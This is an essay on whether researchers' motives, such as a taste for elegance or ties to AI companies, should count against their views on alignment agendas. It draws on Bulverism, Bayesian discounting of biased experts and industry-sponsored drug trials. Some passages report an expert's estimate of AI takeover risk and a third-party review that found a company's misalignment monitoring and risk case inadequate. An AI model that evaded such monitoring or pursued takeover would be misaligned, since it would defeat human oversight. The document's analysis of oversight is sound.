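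If funders treat a 2% chance as 8%, they will value a moonshot at about four times what it is worth and accept too many. This bias would favour the people who complain that funders dislike long odds. But Kahneman and Tversky also noticed that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events, and a funder who treats 2% as zero will reject every moonshot.

The wording of a choice also affects what people choose. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment about a disease that will kill 600 people. When participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% took the certain option. When other participants chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, 78% took the gamble. The options were the same in both versions. Moonshot supporters usually talk about preventing extinction. This presents the choice in terms of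 losses, which may make people more willing to gamble.

We could check for either bias by changing the odds while keeping the payoff the same. If a moonshot's supporter would be almost as enthusiastic about a 0.2% chance of success as about a 2% chance, their judgement depends little on the odds. The same is true of a critic who would still reject the moonshot at 20%.

### Dylan Matthews looks back

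Most of these accusations come from opponents, but Matthews, who made the elegance charge in 2015, has since accused himself. In his 2026 essay, he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong about AI and tries to work out why.

This was partly because he trusted mainstream institutions. If AI were so dangerous, he thought, computer scientists would be publishing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for the shock. They weren't, and only a small community seemed worried. The argument was reasonable if those institutions would have noticed the danger. He now thinks they are worse at predicting the future than he had believed, or have less reason to try.

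Matthews also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism, though he doubts he could have said so at the time. He saw himself as a "grumpy empiricist". Self-driving cars seemed real to him because companies were already testing them, but believing in a machine that could outsmart people seemed to require too many leaps of imagination. This resembles status-quo bias, but Bostrom and Ord describe people who prefer the present state of affairs, whereas Matthews expected it to continue.

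Matthews knows more about his own reasoning than his critics did, but he is reconstructing it eleven years later, knowing how things turned out. He also discloses that he now works for the funder, since renamed, where Karnofsky wrote about hits-based giving. His account is good evidence that an intelligent sceptic can dismiss an idea because it sounds strange, but it doesn't show that strange ideas are usually right. He himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly.

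Matthews was mistaken about how important AI would become. That doesn't help us choose which alignment agenda to support, and he says the people who were right about AI disagreed about its dangers. The three he singles out have done mostly empirical work. Chris Olah more or less founded modern interpretability research and later helped found Anthropic. Amanda Askell shapes the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which does technical safety work. They took a large risk by building careers around a technology that didn't yet exist, but their success isn't evidence for agent foundations. Matthews also doesn't remember everyone he met at the conference, and the people who became famous are easier to remember.

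He trusts this community more now partly because some of its members, such as Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI progress in 2025. But someone can be good at predicting how fast AI will improve without knowing how to make it safe.

Matthews says the bets he once dismissed succeeded, judging by how much influence the people who made them had. henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, replies that this influence may have been harmful. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, helped invent training on human feedback as a way to align models, but the method also made chatbots useful enough to sell. People from the same community worked out early that larger models would improve predictably, which made it less risky for companies to spend heavily on them. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway.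 Karnofsky had advised funders to consider a project's worst plausible outcome as well as its best, and the worst outcome here was that an alignment agenda would work well enough to speed up AI.

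## The charge of deference to AI companies

The charge of deference is that people who dismiss moonshot agendas have drifted, perhaps without noticing, towards research that AI companies welcome. Companies had strong reasons to adopt training on human feedback. Other agendas would require a company to spend time or money, and a few would end its present business.

AI companies can welcome inoculation prompting more easily than Scientist AI, which would compete with the agents they sell. But a moonshot agenda isn't always inconvenient. A theorist who spends ten years on proofs doesn't inconvenience a company unless someone asks it to wait for the results, whereas an evaluations team can delay a product by finding a dangerous ability in it. The belief that suits a company best is that it can keep building more capable models while researchers work out how to control them. People who believe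 this will see little point in an agenda that needs decades or a halt in development.

### Employers and funders

Most of the people Arb Research counted as working on trained models are at AI companies. One commenter in a forum discussion estimated that the leading companies employ over half of the talent in AI safety, though talent can't be measured precisely. The commenter also thought that the companies' incentives strongly influence the field's opinion of how hard alignment is.

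Researchers outside AI companies often depend on a few donors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Universities offer more independence but can't compete on pay. The average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

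*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, a paper about medical research, gives a reason to single out company money, even though a theorist who wants a grant also has someone to please. Everyone has professional interests and past experiences, but a sponsor's money amplifies one set of interests across many people. Theorists' biases will partly cancel out if their tastes differ, but the biases of a thousand people who own shares in the same company won't.

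### Pay, access, publication and friendship

Ruth, the invented researcher who joined an AI company, might hold $1 million of its shares. If she thinks a public warning about its next model has a 10% chance of halving the value of her shares, the expected cost to her of giving that warning is 0.1 × ½ × $1 million, or $50,000. She has no such financial reason to prefer one alignment agenda to another if the company pays her the same for both. Her shares are therefore more likely to affect her opinion of how dangerous the company is than her opinion of agent foundations.

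Access to models affects people outside the companies as well. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. Some company employees report having little more access than academics, so this feeling may be exaggerated, but it can still persuade someone to take an industry job. Researchers who stay outside but rely on a company's cooperation have a reason not to annoy it. Agent foundations research doesn't require access to models, so companies have less influence over the people who do it but can also ignore them more easily.

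Companies can also decide what their researchers publish. Transformer reports that OpenAI, DeepMind and similar companies began restricting publication around 2022, as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most of their comments were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. This affected which projects people took on, he said, because nobody wants to work for months on a paper the company may not release. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, said that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

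This evidence comes from one company and perhaps one anonymous source, but the mechanism is important. A reviewer who blocks one paper can deter researchers from writing ten others, which a search for suppressed papers would miss.

Transformer also accuses the companies of advertising the dangers of AI to present themselves as the responsible people to build it. Both accusations could be true, since a chief executive's general warning is different from a paper about a particular model's faults. But together they make it hard for a company to do anything that counts in its favour, because publishing an alarming result can be called advertising and not publishing one can be called concealment. A critic who wants to test the charge should say beforehand which kinds of result a self-interested company would hold back.

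Personal relationships may be the hardest influence to remove. According to Transformer, probably few safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area lack close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. Its interviewees thought that people generally handle these relationships in good faith. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about hits-based giving, is married to the president of Anthropic. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he says that he could not claim to be impartial even if his wife gave up her shares, and that his new post would give him no authority over grants. Keeping someone out of certain decisions is sensible, but they may still find a spouse's arguments more persuasive than a stranger's.

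### Sam's choice of adviser

A convenient view can spread without any of these influences. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth imagines that Sam runs an AI company, wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. Sam may want the strategy only for show, or he may be sincerely worried but prone to rationalise. He consults two clever advisers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. On a loose reading, Paul's theory might allow that racing is sometimes good. Sam makes Paul's theory the company's official one and carries on racing. The version his staff eventually learn is even more favourable to racing, and is no longer quite what Paul believes.

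The characters in Wentworth's story are obviously named after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, though Wentworth says he chose the names for no particular reason. In the story, Paul is honest. He held his opinion before he met Sam, and nobody paid him to change it.

The same thing can happen to a whole field. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 20 think that companies can race safely. The companies hire 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the other 80. Now 75% of the companies' safety researchers hold this view, compared with about 6% of the researchers outside. A visitor to the companies who assumes that the people closest to the technology know best may well adopt the view, and it will then have spread without any of the 100 changing their mind.

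A competing explanation for the success of Christiano's views is that his arguments persuaded people. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo treats Christiano's extensive public writings as the main arguments that changed the alignment community's outlook. People with no connection to an AI company could read them and agree. The two explanations are hard to separate because Dario Amodei, who also helped work out the more empirical approach, went on to lead Anthropic. It would help to know how many researchers agreed with Christiano before any company adopted his ideas. If most did, Sam's choice can't have made much difference.

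### Sponsored drug trials

The best evidence that sponsors influence research comes from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

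| Outcome | How likely in industry-sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The results favour the product | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| The overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

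Careless methods don't seem to be the reason. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. But a sponsor can get a good result by choosing a convenient question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be faultless without revealing that a competitor's drug works better. Similarly, an AI company might carefully compare two ways of training its next model without asking whether to train it at all.

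We can't apply the figure of 1.27 to alignment. Medical researchers could calculate it because many trials with different sponsors had tested whether a treatment works. Alignment agendas address different questions, some of which won't be answered for years. The charge is also mainly about which questions people choose to work on, so studies of how sponsors affect research topics are a closer comparison.

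Studies of corporate influence on research agendas have had mixed results. The University of Sydney (2018) announced a review of 36 articles on the subject, 19 of which showed that industry tends to favour work on things it can sell. In one example from *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry were about lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food. However, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded nutrition studies and others, although few of the studies disclosed money from the food industry. Research on whether business ties distort what universities study has also given conflicting answers. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* suggests this may be because much of it relies on asking the researchers themselves,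 who may not notice the influence.

The research on exercise is a useful comparison for alignment. Lack of exercise really is bad for people, so each study could be sound and the researchers could be proud of it. The harm, if there is any, is that fewer people study processed food. Likewise, inoculation prompting could be good research even if company money has drawn too many people into work like it.

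Sponsors don't always benefit from flattering results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, among animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs, those without industry money reported larger benefits. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know if its drug works. An AI company similarly needs to know if its model will delete a customer's files. It has less to gain from learning that it should stop building models, so I expect its research to be least reliable on that question.

 

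### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) explains why he was taking a job at a company that he thought might help destroy humanity. He had studied AI risks at Open Philanthropy since 2019, and was going to help design Claude's character. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future. He also thinks that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

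Carlsmith says his job at Anthropic might stop him from saying what he thinks, or might change what he thinks. To limit the first danger, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He can publish anything else in his own name, though he keeps the communications staff informed about his writing on AI. He also expects informal pressure, and says that if he could no longer write roughly what he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

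The second danger is harder to limit. Carlsmith had published his main views before he joined Anthropic. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose their value. He admits that some risk of distorting incentives remains. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all, since he might have to judge whether a model was safe to release and could lose a lot of money by saying no. The question is a good one, because refusing shares is one of the few precautions that someone in his position can take completely.

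Another reader thought the essay made a full case against taking the job and then reached the opposite conclusion. A third replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. Readers can't tell from the essay which view is right, since someone rationalising and someone making a close decision would both list serious objections and then take the job.

Carlsmith's later opinions may be more informative, but they will need careful reading. He rightly declines to promise that what he learns won't bring him closer to his colleagues' views, since one reason to join is to find out what outsiders can't. If he comes to think better of Anthropic's safety work after seeing it, the change could reflect what he learned. It would be more suspicious if he became less worried about matters on which insiders have no special knowledge, such as whether governments could enforce a treaty. Readers can compare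 his later opinions with his earlier essays.

### METR and Anthropic's risk report

Company researchers can fairly reply that they know things their critics don't. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has seen some of this information. Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

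The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Inside information can make a company look worse, since examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

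Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that its models were safe enough, and its argument was inadequate, yet METR still thought the conclusion was probably true. An interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false. But METR's judgement gives little support to the research that AI companies favour. If the models were safe because they weren't capable enough to do great harm, that protection will weaken as they improve, and someone will still need an alignment method that works.

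METR may not be independent enough to settle the matter. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who hopes for access next year might soften a criticism without being asked.

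If METR was softening its criticism, it still published findings that were unflattering to Anthropic. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for a slowdown. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers. That may be true, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment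 on the points where the company's private knowledge matters most.

### Independent groups that choose the same work

Another reply is that people who don't work for AI companies often choose similar research. Non-profits such as Apollo and Redwood also experiment on current models, and academics have taken up interpretability. If they made the same choice without the same incentives, the incentives would be a poor explanation for it.

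Agreement among non-profits is weaker evidence if they aren't independent of one another. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the enthusiasm for interpretability to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Two academics in the field gave an equally unflattering explanation in 2024: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. If a company's leaders influence a funder that supports five non-profits, agreement among the five is closer to one opinion than to five.

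Yet Wentworth also thinks well of interpretability. He has little sympathy for the AI companies, so his approval is better evidence of its value than approval from another non-profit with the same donors. He could be right about its value even if Hendrycks is right about why the work became popular.

### Christiano's warning

The real Paul Christiano became harder to cast as the convenient adviser in November 2026, when he began a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He put the chance of this in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

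Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms now. In his interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he argued that they should at least wait until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He also said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, a less comfortable opinion than the one Sam adopted.

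According to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September and said at the time that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His later call for a halt suggests that closeness to a company does not reliably soften people's opinions.

The warning counts less against the parable itself. Wentworth never said that Paul was dishonest or that he approved of the company's version of his theory. A company can accept the convenient parts of an adviser's opinion and ignore the rest, and Christiano's change of tone gives us a chance to see whether OpenAI does this. It may want him on its board because it takes his warnings seriously, or because his presence reassures people. The first explanation becomes more likely if OpenAI pauses its work on algorithms, and the second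 if it doesn't, although a company might also fully believe the warning and carry on because it expects its competitors to.

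## Whether a motive can count against a view

Even if theorists love elegance, technical researchers dread politicians, and company staff come to favour whatever suits their employer, a funder would still want to know whether these motives make the research less likely to work. Some people think they have no bearing on its chances, and that discussing them is only a distraction.

### Bulverism

In an essay from the 1940s, the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis criticized the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how the error came about. He called it Bulverism, after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver. In a passage that Worldview Bulletin quotes, five-year-old Ezekiel hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Ezekiel concludes that he never needs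 to refute anybody.

The father is a man, and male pride may really be why he was holding forth about triangles. He is also right about them.

In another of C. S. Lewis's examples, a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. You may suspect wishful thinking, but you can't find out the balance by studying his wishes. You have to "sit down and work through the sum yourself" (quoted in Futility Closet, 2023). If his sum is wrong, you can then ask why.

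C. S. Lewis has no objection to explaining a view psychologically once it has been refuted. Leopold Aschenbrenner kept to this order when he criticised theoretical work, because his stated reason was that deep learning advances by experiment. It is less clear whether John Wentworth does. He assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, links to other people's arguments for this, and then explains why people make the mistake. A reader who has followed the links and agrees can fairly go on to the explanation, but anyone else gets the explanation before the refutation. One commenter called this sort of armchair psychology by far their least favourite kind of post on the forum.

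A comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes another passage, which distinguishes ordinary causes of belief from the special kind of cause we call a reason. A Bulverist tries to show that other people's beliefs have only ordinary causes while his own have reasons. Alignment researchers do this when they attribute a rival's agenda to taste or salary and their own to its merits.

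Logic textbooks treat Bulverism as a case of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that she will lose her seat otherwise. We can't infer from her motive that the position is wrong. If she had adopted it at a cost to her campaign funds, we might admire her courage, but we couldn't infer that the position was right. Similarly, we can't infer that a diagnosis in alignment is wrong because it is flattering. Paul Christiano's warning about an AI takeover may be awkward for a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board, but that doesn't make it true.

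### If nobody's judgement counts

Robert Wiblin used a different argument against Dylan Matthews, who had suggested that computer scientists talked each other into believing in computer science. He asked readers to imagine that the people most worried about AI were chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors. Nobody could call their worry self-serving, but almost everyone would take it less seriously, because people in those jobs know little about AI. A critic who dismisses experts because they have an interest, and everyone else because they lack knowledge, cannot be persuaded by anyone else's judgement.

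Wiblin also points out that many people had found it reassuring when computer scientists seemed unconcerned. If their calm was evidence that AI is safe, their alarm has to be evidence that it isn't. He thinks people close to a technology naturally notice its dangers first, and guesses that physicists or their neighbours were the first to worry about nuclear weapons.

This is a good reply to someone who gives the experts no weight. But Matthews could have given them some weight, only less than he would give equally knowledgeable people with nothing at stake. Wiblin seems to leave room for this, since he says pointing out biases is unhelpful unless one has evidence of how large they are. He even mentions a bias that might affect his own side, which is that people throughout history have believed they were living at a crucial moment and have usually been wrong.

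His argument is weaker when the question is what to do about AI. Physicists knew better than anyone whether an atomic bomb would work, but that didn't make them the best judges of whether a treaty could control it. A theorist may know a great deal about agent foundations but no more than a well-read civil servant does about whether a campaign for regulation would do more good than her research. Her expertise counts for less on that question, but she has just as much at stake in the answer.

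### When the cause of a belief matters

We often can't check the reasoning behind a claim ourselves, so we have to rely on what we know about its source. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody can examine all the continuations behind a move it recommends. We trust the move because we know how the program searches, so it is sensible to judge the recommendation by its origin.

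Explaining what caused a belief doesn't necessarily discredit it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. The word "just" makes "you just believe that because" an accusation, since it implies that the cause is no reason at all. A researcher who believes in inoculation prompting because she watched it work likewise has a good reason for her belief, but one who believes in it because her salary depends on it may not.

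A debunking argument tries to show that the cause of a belief has no connection with whether the belief is true. Some researchers argue that people believe in gods because the human mind is too quick to detect agents, and senses someone in a rustle of leaves when nobody is there. Several philosophers object that this commits the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy*, a 2021 post on the Blog of the APA, rejects the objection. The feeling that someone is there is poor evidence if the mind would produce it either way.

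The belief could still be true. As Klement points out, a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the source is wrong more often than right. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare, though he mentions teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. A taste for elegance would be anti-reliable if beautiful agendas were less likely to succeed than ugly ones, which is possible, but the critics would have to show it.

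Klement also argues that explaining a belief by its motives is a good reply when someone has argued from the belief's existence to its truth. For example, someone might say that so many clever people work on interpretability that there must be something in it, meaning that its promise best explains its popularity. The critics who attribute its popularity to grantmakers' opinions and free pizza offer a competing explanation. If theirs is better, the argument from popularity fails, leaving whatever other reasons there are for or against interpretability.

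### What a debunker has to show

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how we come to reject what people tell us by calling them biased. He uses "bias" to mean a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on some question. A biased person may be right on a particular occasion, but we have a reason to trust their word less.

Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, but you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because fathers tend to favour their own children, without relying on your own opinion of Kirsten's playing. But suppose he is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne calls this an "enlightening" factor,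 meaning one that tends to counteract the bias. If you know about his training, the fact that he is Aksel's father is no longer enough to discredit him.

To debunk a theorist in this way, a critic needs evidence that a love of mathematics distorts people's judgement of alignment agendas, and evidence that it has affected this theorist's judgement. Showing that she enjoys her work is not enough, since she could enjoy it and still judge it accurately. The critic also has to look for enlightening factors, such as a record of giving up favourite projects when they disappoint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, announced in 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed. Ballantyne doubts that people usually look for such factors. They take their own view to be objective, so when someone disagrees they search for what is wrong with that person.

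The critic's own judgement must also be free of the bias, or the strategy will, as Ballantyne puts it, "explode in our hands". For example, an interpretability researcher who finds her own subject beautiful can't use this strategy against theorists.

One shortcut for showing that an opponent is biased is to reason that I am right, so she is wrong, and since she is clever and well informed, bias must explain her mistake. Ballantyne rejects this argument because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, however expert. A similar argument can work when the evidence against a view is overwhelming, as it is for clever members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs from space. Neither supporters nor critics of agent foundations have evidence that strong.

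Another shortcut is to conclude that the other person in a disagreement is biased and you aren't. Ballantyne quotes the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who admits that he thinks this way about some of his colleagues and that he risks sounding like "a bit of a jerk". But people are bad at noticing their own biases. Ballantyne compares them to a pilot flying so high that lack of oxygen may have impaired her thinking. Her fuel calculations will seem fine to her either way, so rechecking them won't help. She needs an oxygen detector, or some other check that doesn't depend on her own state of mind.

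### An agenda with a 10% chance

A simple calculation shows how much a successful diagnosis should change our minds. Imagine 1,000 alignment agendas that all look equally promising to a funder, although only 100 of them are good. Each one starts with a 10% chance of being good. The funder consults an expert who would endorse a good agenda 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. He endorses 80 of the good ones and 180 of the bad ones, so the chance that an agenda he endorses is good is

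80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 0.31,

or about 31%.

Now suppose that he enjoys this kind of research so much that he would endorse a good agenda 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 agendas, 100 of them good, he endorses 90 good ones and 540 bad ones, so his endorsement raises the chance that an agenda is good from 10% to only 90/630, or about 14%. If he would endorse every agenda of this kind, the funder learns nothing from his endorsement and the chance stays at 10%.

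So a funder who trusted the expert's endorsement, and then learns how much he enjoys the research, should lower their estimate from 31% to 14%. Greater enthusiasm could lower it further, but not below 10%, where it stood before the expert spoke. To go below that, the funder would need an argument against the agenda itself, or evidence that the expert is more likely to endorse a bad agenda than a good one. The 10% might also be too high if the funder formed it by listening to other enthusiasts.

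The calculation works the same way for a critic. When the reliable expert rejects an agenda, its chance of being good falls from 10% to 20/740, or about 3%. Suppose another expert dislikes long odds, or works for a company that would find the agenda inconvenient, and would reject a bad agenda 90% of the time and a good one 60% of the time. His rejection lowers the chance only to 60/870, or about 7%. If he would reject any agenda of this kind, the chance stays at 10%. Supporters of a moonshot can therefore undo some or all of the drop by showing that a critic is biased, but they can't raise the chance above 10% that way.

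| Expert | Endorses a good agenda | Endorses a bad agenda | Chance the agenda is good if he endorses it | Chance if he rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Enthusiast | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Sceptic | 40% | 10% | 31% | 7% |
| Endorses everything | 100% | 100% | 10% | never rejects |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | never endorses | 10% |

With these figures, the enthusiast's rejection is as strong evidence as the reliable expert's, and the same is true of the sceptic's endorsement. An expert's bias is a reason to discount his view only when the view is the one his bias would lead us to expect. The mathematicians' love of their subject was no reason to doubt them when they announced that their programme had largely failed.

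The calculation also suggests a way out of Wiblin's dilemma, which is that the funder would do better to find someone who understands the subject and has no stake in the answer. A chef with no stake might endorse good agendas 55% of the time and bad ones 45% of the time, a little better than guessing. Her endorsement would raise the chance that an agenda is good to about 12%. The enthusiast's endorsement is still slightly more informative, raising it to 14%.

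Even an unbiased expert's endorsement may need discounting. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will call only experts who support the lawyer's side. Suppose an AI company consults five experts of the reliable kind, who judge independently, and tells the funder only about one who endorsed its agenda. If the agenda is bad, the chance that at least one of the five would endorse it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it is good, at least one almost certainly would. The endorsement therefore raises the chance that the agenda is good to only about 14%, the same as the enthusiast's endorsement does. The experts' judgement was not at fault, though the company's may have been.

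All these figures concern testimony, where the funder takes someone's word. If the funder follows every step of a theorist's proof and accepts its premises, the theorist's love of proofs no longer matters, just as the man's wishes stop mattering once you have checked his bank balance. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* adds that an argument's premises may still depend on someone's word even if its reasoning doesn't. For instance, a reader can check the statistics in a company's paper on a training method, but has to trust the company about how many failed attempts it left out.

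Most people can only partly check an argument about alignment, so the motives of the person making it matter a little. Someone who badly wants a conclusion may go through twenty arguments for it and publish the one whose flaw is hardest to find. If that argument survives an hour's scrutiny, it is weaker evidence than an equally scrutinized argument from someone who would have been happy with either answer. A reader who suspects such a motive has a good reason to correct for it by examining the argument for longer.

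### When every reply confirms the diagnosis

Wentworth expects anyone who flinches from a hard problem to replace each refuted reason with another. But people with several good reasons would do that too, so this behavior is weak evidence of flinching.

Suppose Carol, the imaginary researcher, has just lost an argument about why she works on an easier problem, and there is a 50% chance that she is flinching from the harder one. Suppose also that a researcher who is flinching would offer a new reason 95% of the time, and one with several sound reasons would do so 90% of the time. Hearing a new reason from Carol then raises the chance that she is flinching only to 51%. If a critic hears such reasons from ten researchers and grows more certain each time, his certainty comes mostly from his own theory.

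It would be more telling if Carol's confidence never fell. If she rests her case mainly on one argument and is exactly as sure after it is refuted, that argument probably wasn't what convinced her. We might also ask her to list all her reasons in advance, so we can tell the ones she already had from the ones she invented under pressure.

A critic also can't consistently count both an admission and a denial as support for his charge. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that Carol will admit to flinching, and that an admission would raise his estimate that she flinched from 50% to 90%. His estimates after the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the 50% he started with. A denial should therefore lower his estimate to about 46%. The change is small because most people would deny the charge whether or not it was true.

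Gabriel Alfour ends his essay on escapism with a gentler version of the same move. He expects readers to object that his campaign's results apply only to the UK, or that signing a statement isn't regulation. He grants that these objections are fair and says he may answer them at greater length. In the meantime, he asks readers to consider why they came to mind first.

Alfour's question is easier to defend than Wentworth's remark, because it doesn't dismiss the objections and readers can look for evidence to answer it. But the objections are obvious ones, since anyone assessing a success asks whether it would work elsewhere and whether it achieved what matters. Readers could check their own motives by recalling the last alignment experiment they admired and asking whether they were as quick to object that it covered only small models, or that a better score isn't safety. If they were, their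 reaction to the campaign was probably just a habit of criticism, but if such objections occur to them only when the subject is politics, Alfour may have a point.

The request works less well in an argument. A commenter questioned how much it meant that 35 MPs had signed, and the exchange grew heated. Alfour replied that the commenter had misread the essay, had "simply got triggered", and should pause. The commenter had overlooked two debates in the House of Lords and had already apologised for it, and that correction was useful. But whether he was upset has no bearing on how many MPs signed or how much their signatures mean, which readers can check for themselves.

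### Where diagnoses are useful

Legislators and funders often have to choose between experts whose arguments they can't follow. A member of parliament may hear from a company researcher who says monitoring will keep AI under control and a campaigner who says only a ban will. She can't inspect the monitoring, but she can ask what each of them would have said if the opposite were true, whether either has ever conceded something that hurt their own side, and whether anyone equally knowledgeable with nothing to gain agrees with them. Her answers should affect how much she relies on each of them, and she can change her mind if someone later explains the arguments to her.

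Institutions can also guard against bias without accusing anyone of it. Ballantyne gives the example of recusal, in which journal editors and college deans step back from decisions where they might favour someone. Nobody has to prove what an editor would have done if she had stayed. He is unsure how to extend this to intellectual life, and adds that we can't always rely on people to know when to recuse themselves. A funder could therefore set rules beforehand, for example that nobody votes on a grant to a former colleague or on a project that would affect the value of their shares.

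If a funder in a small field excluded all reviewers who liked a moonshot agenda, worked on a rival one or had friends on either side, it might have nobody left who understood the proposal. It could instead let experts with a stake in the decision explain the proposal and answer questions, but leave the vote to people with less at stake.

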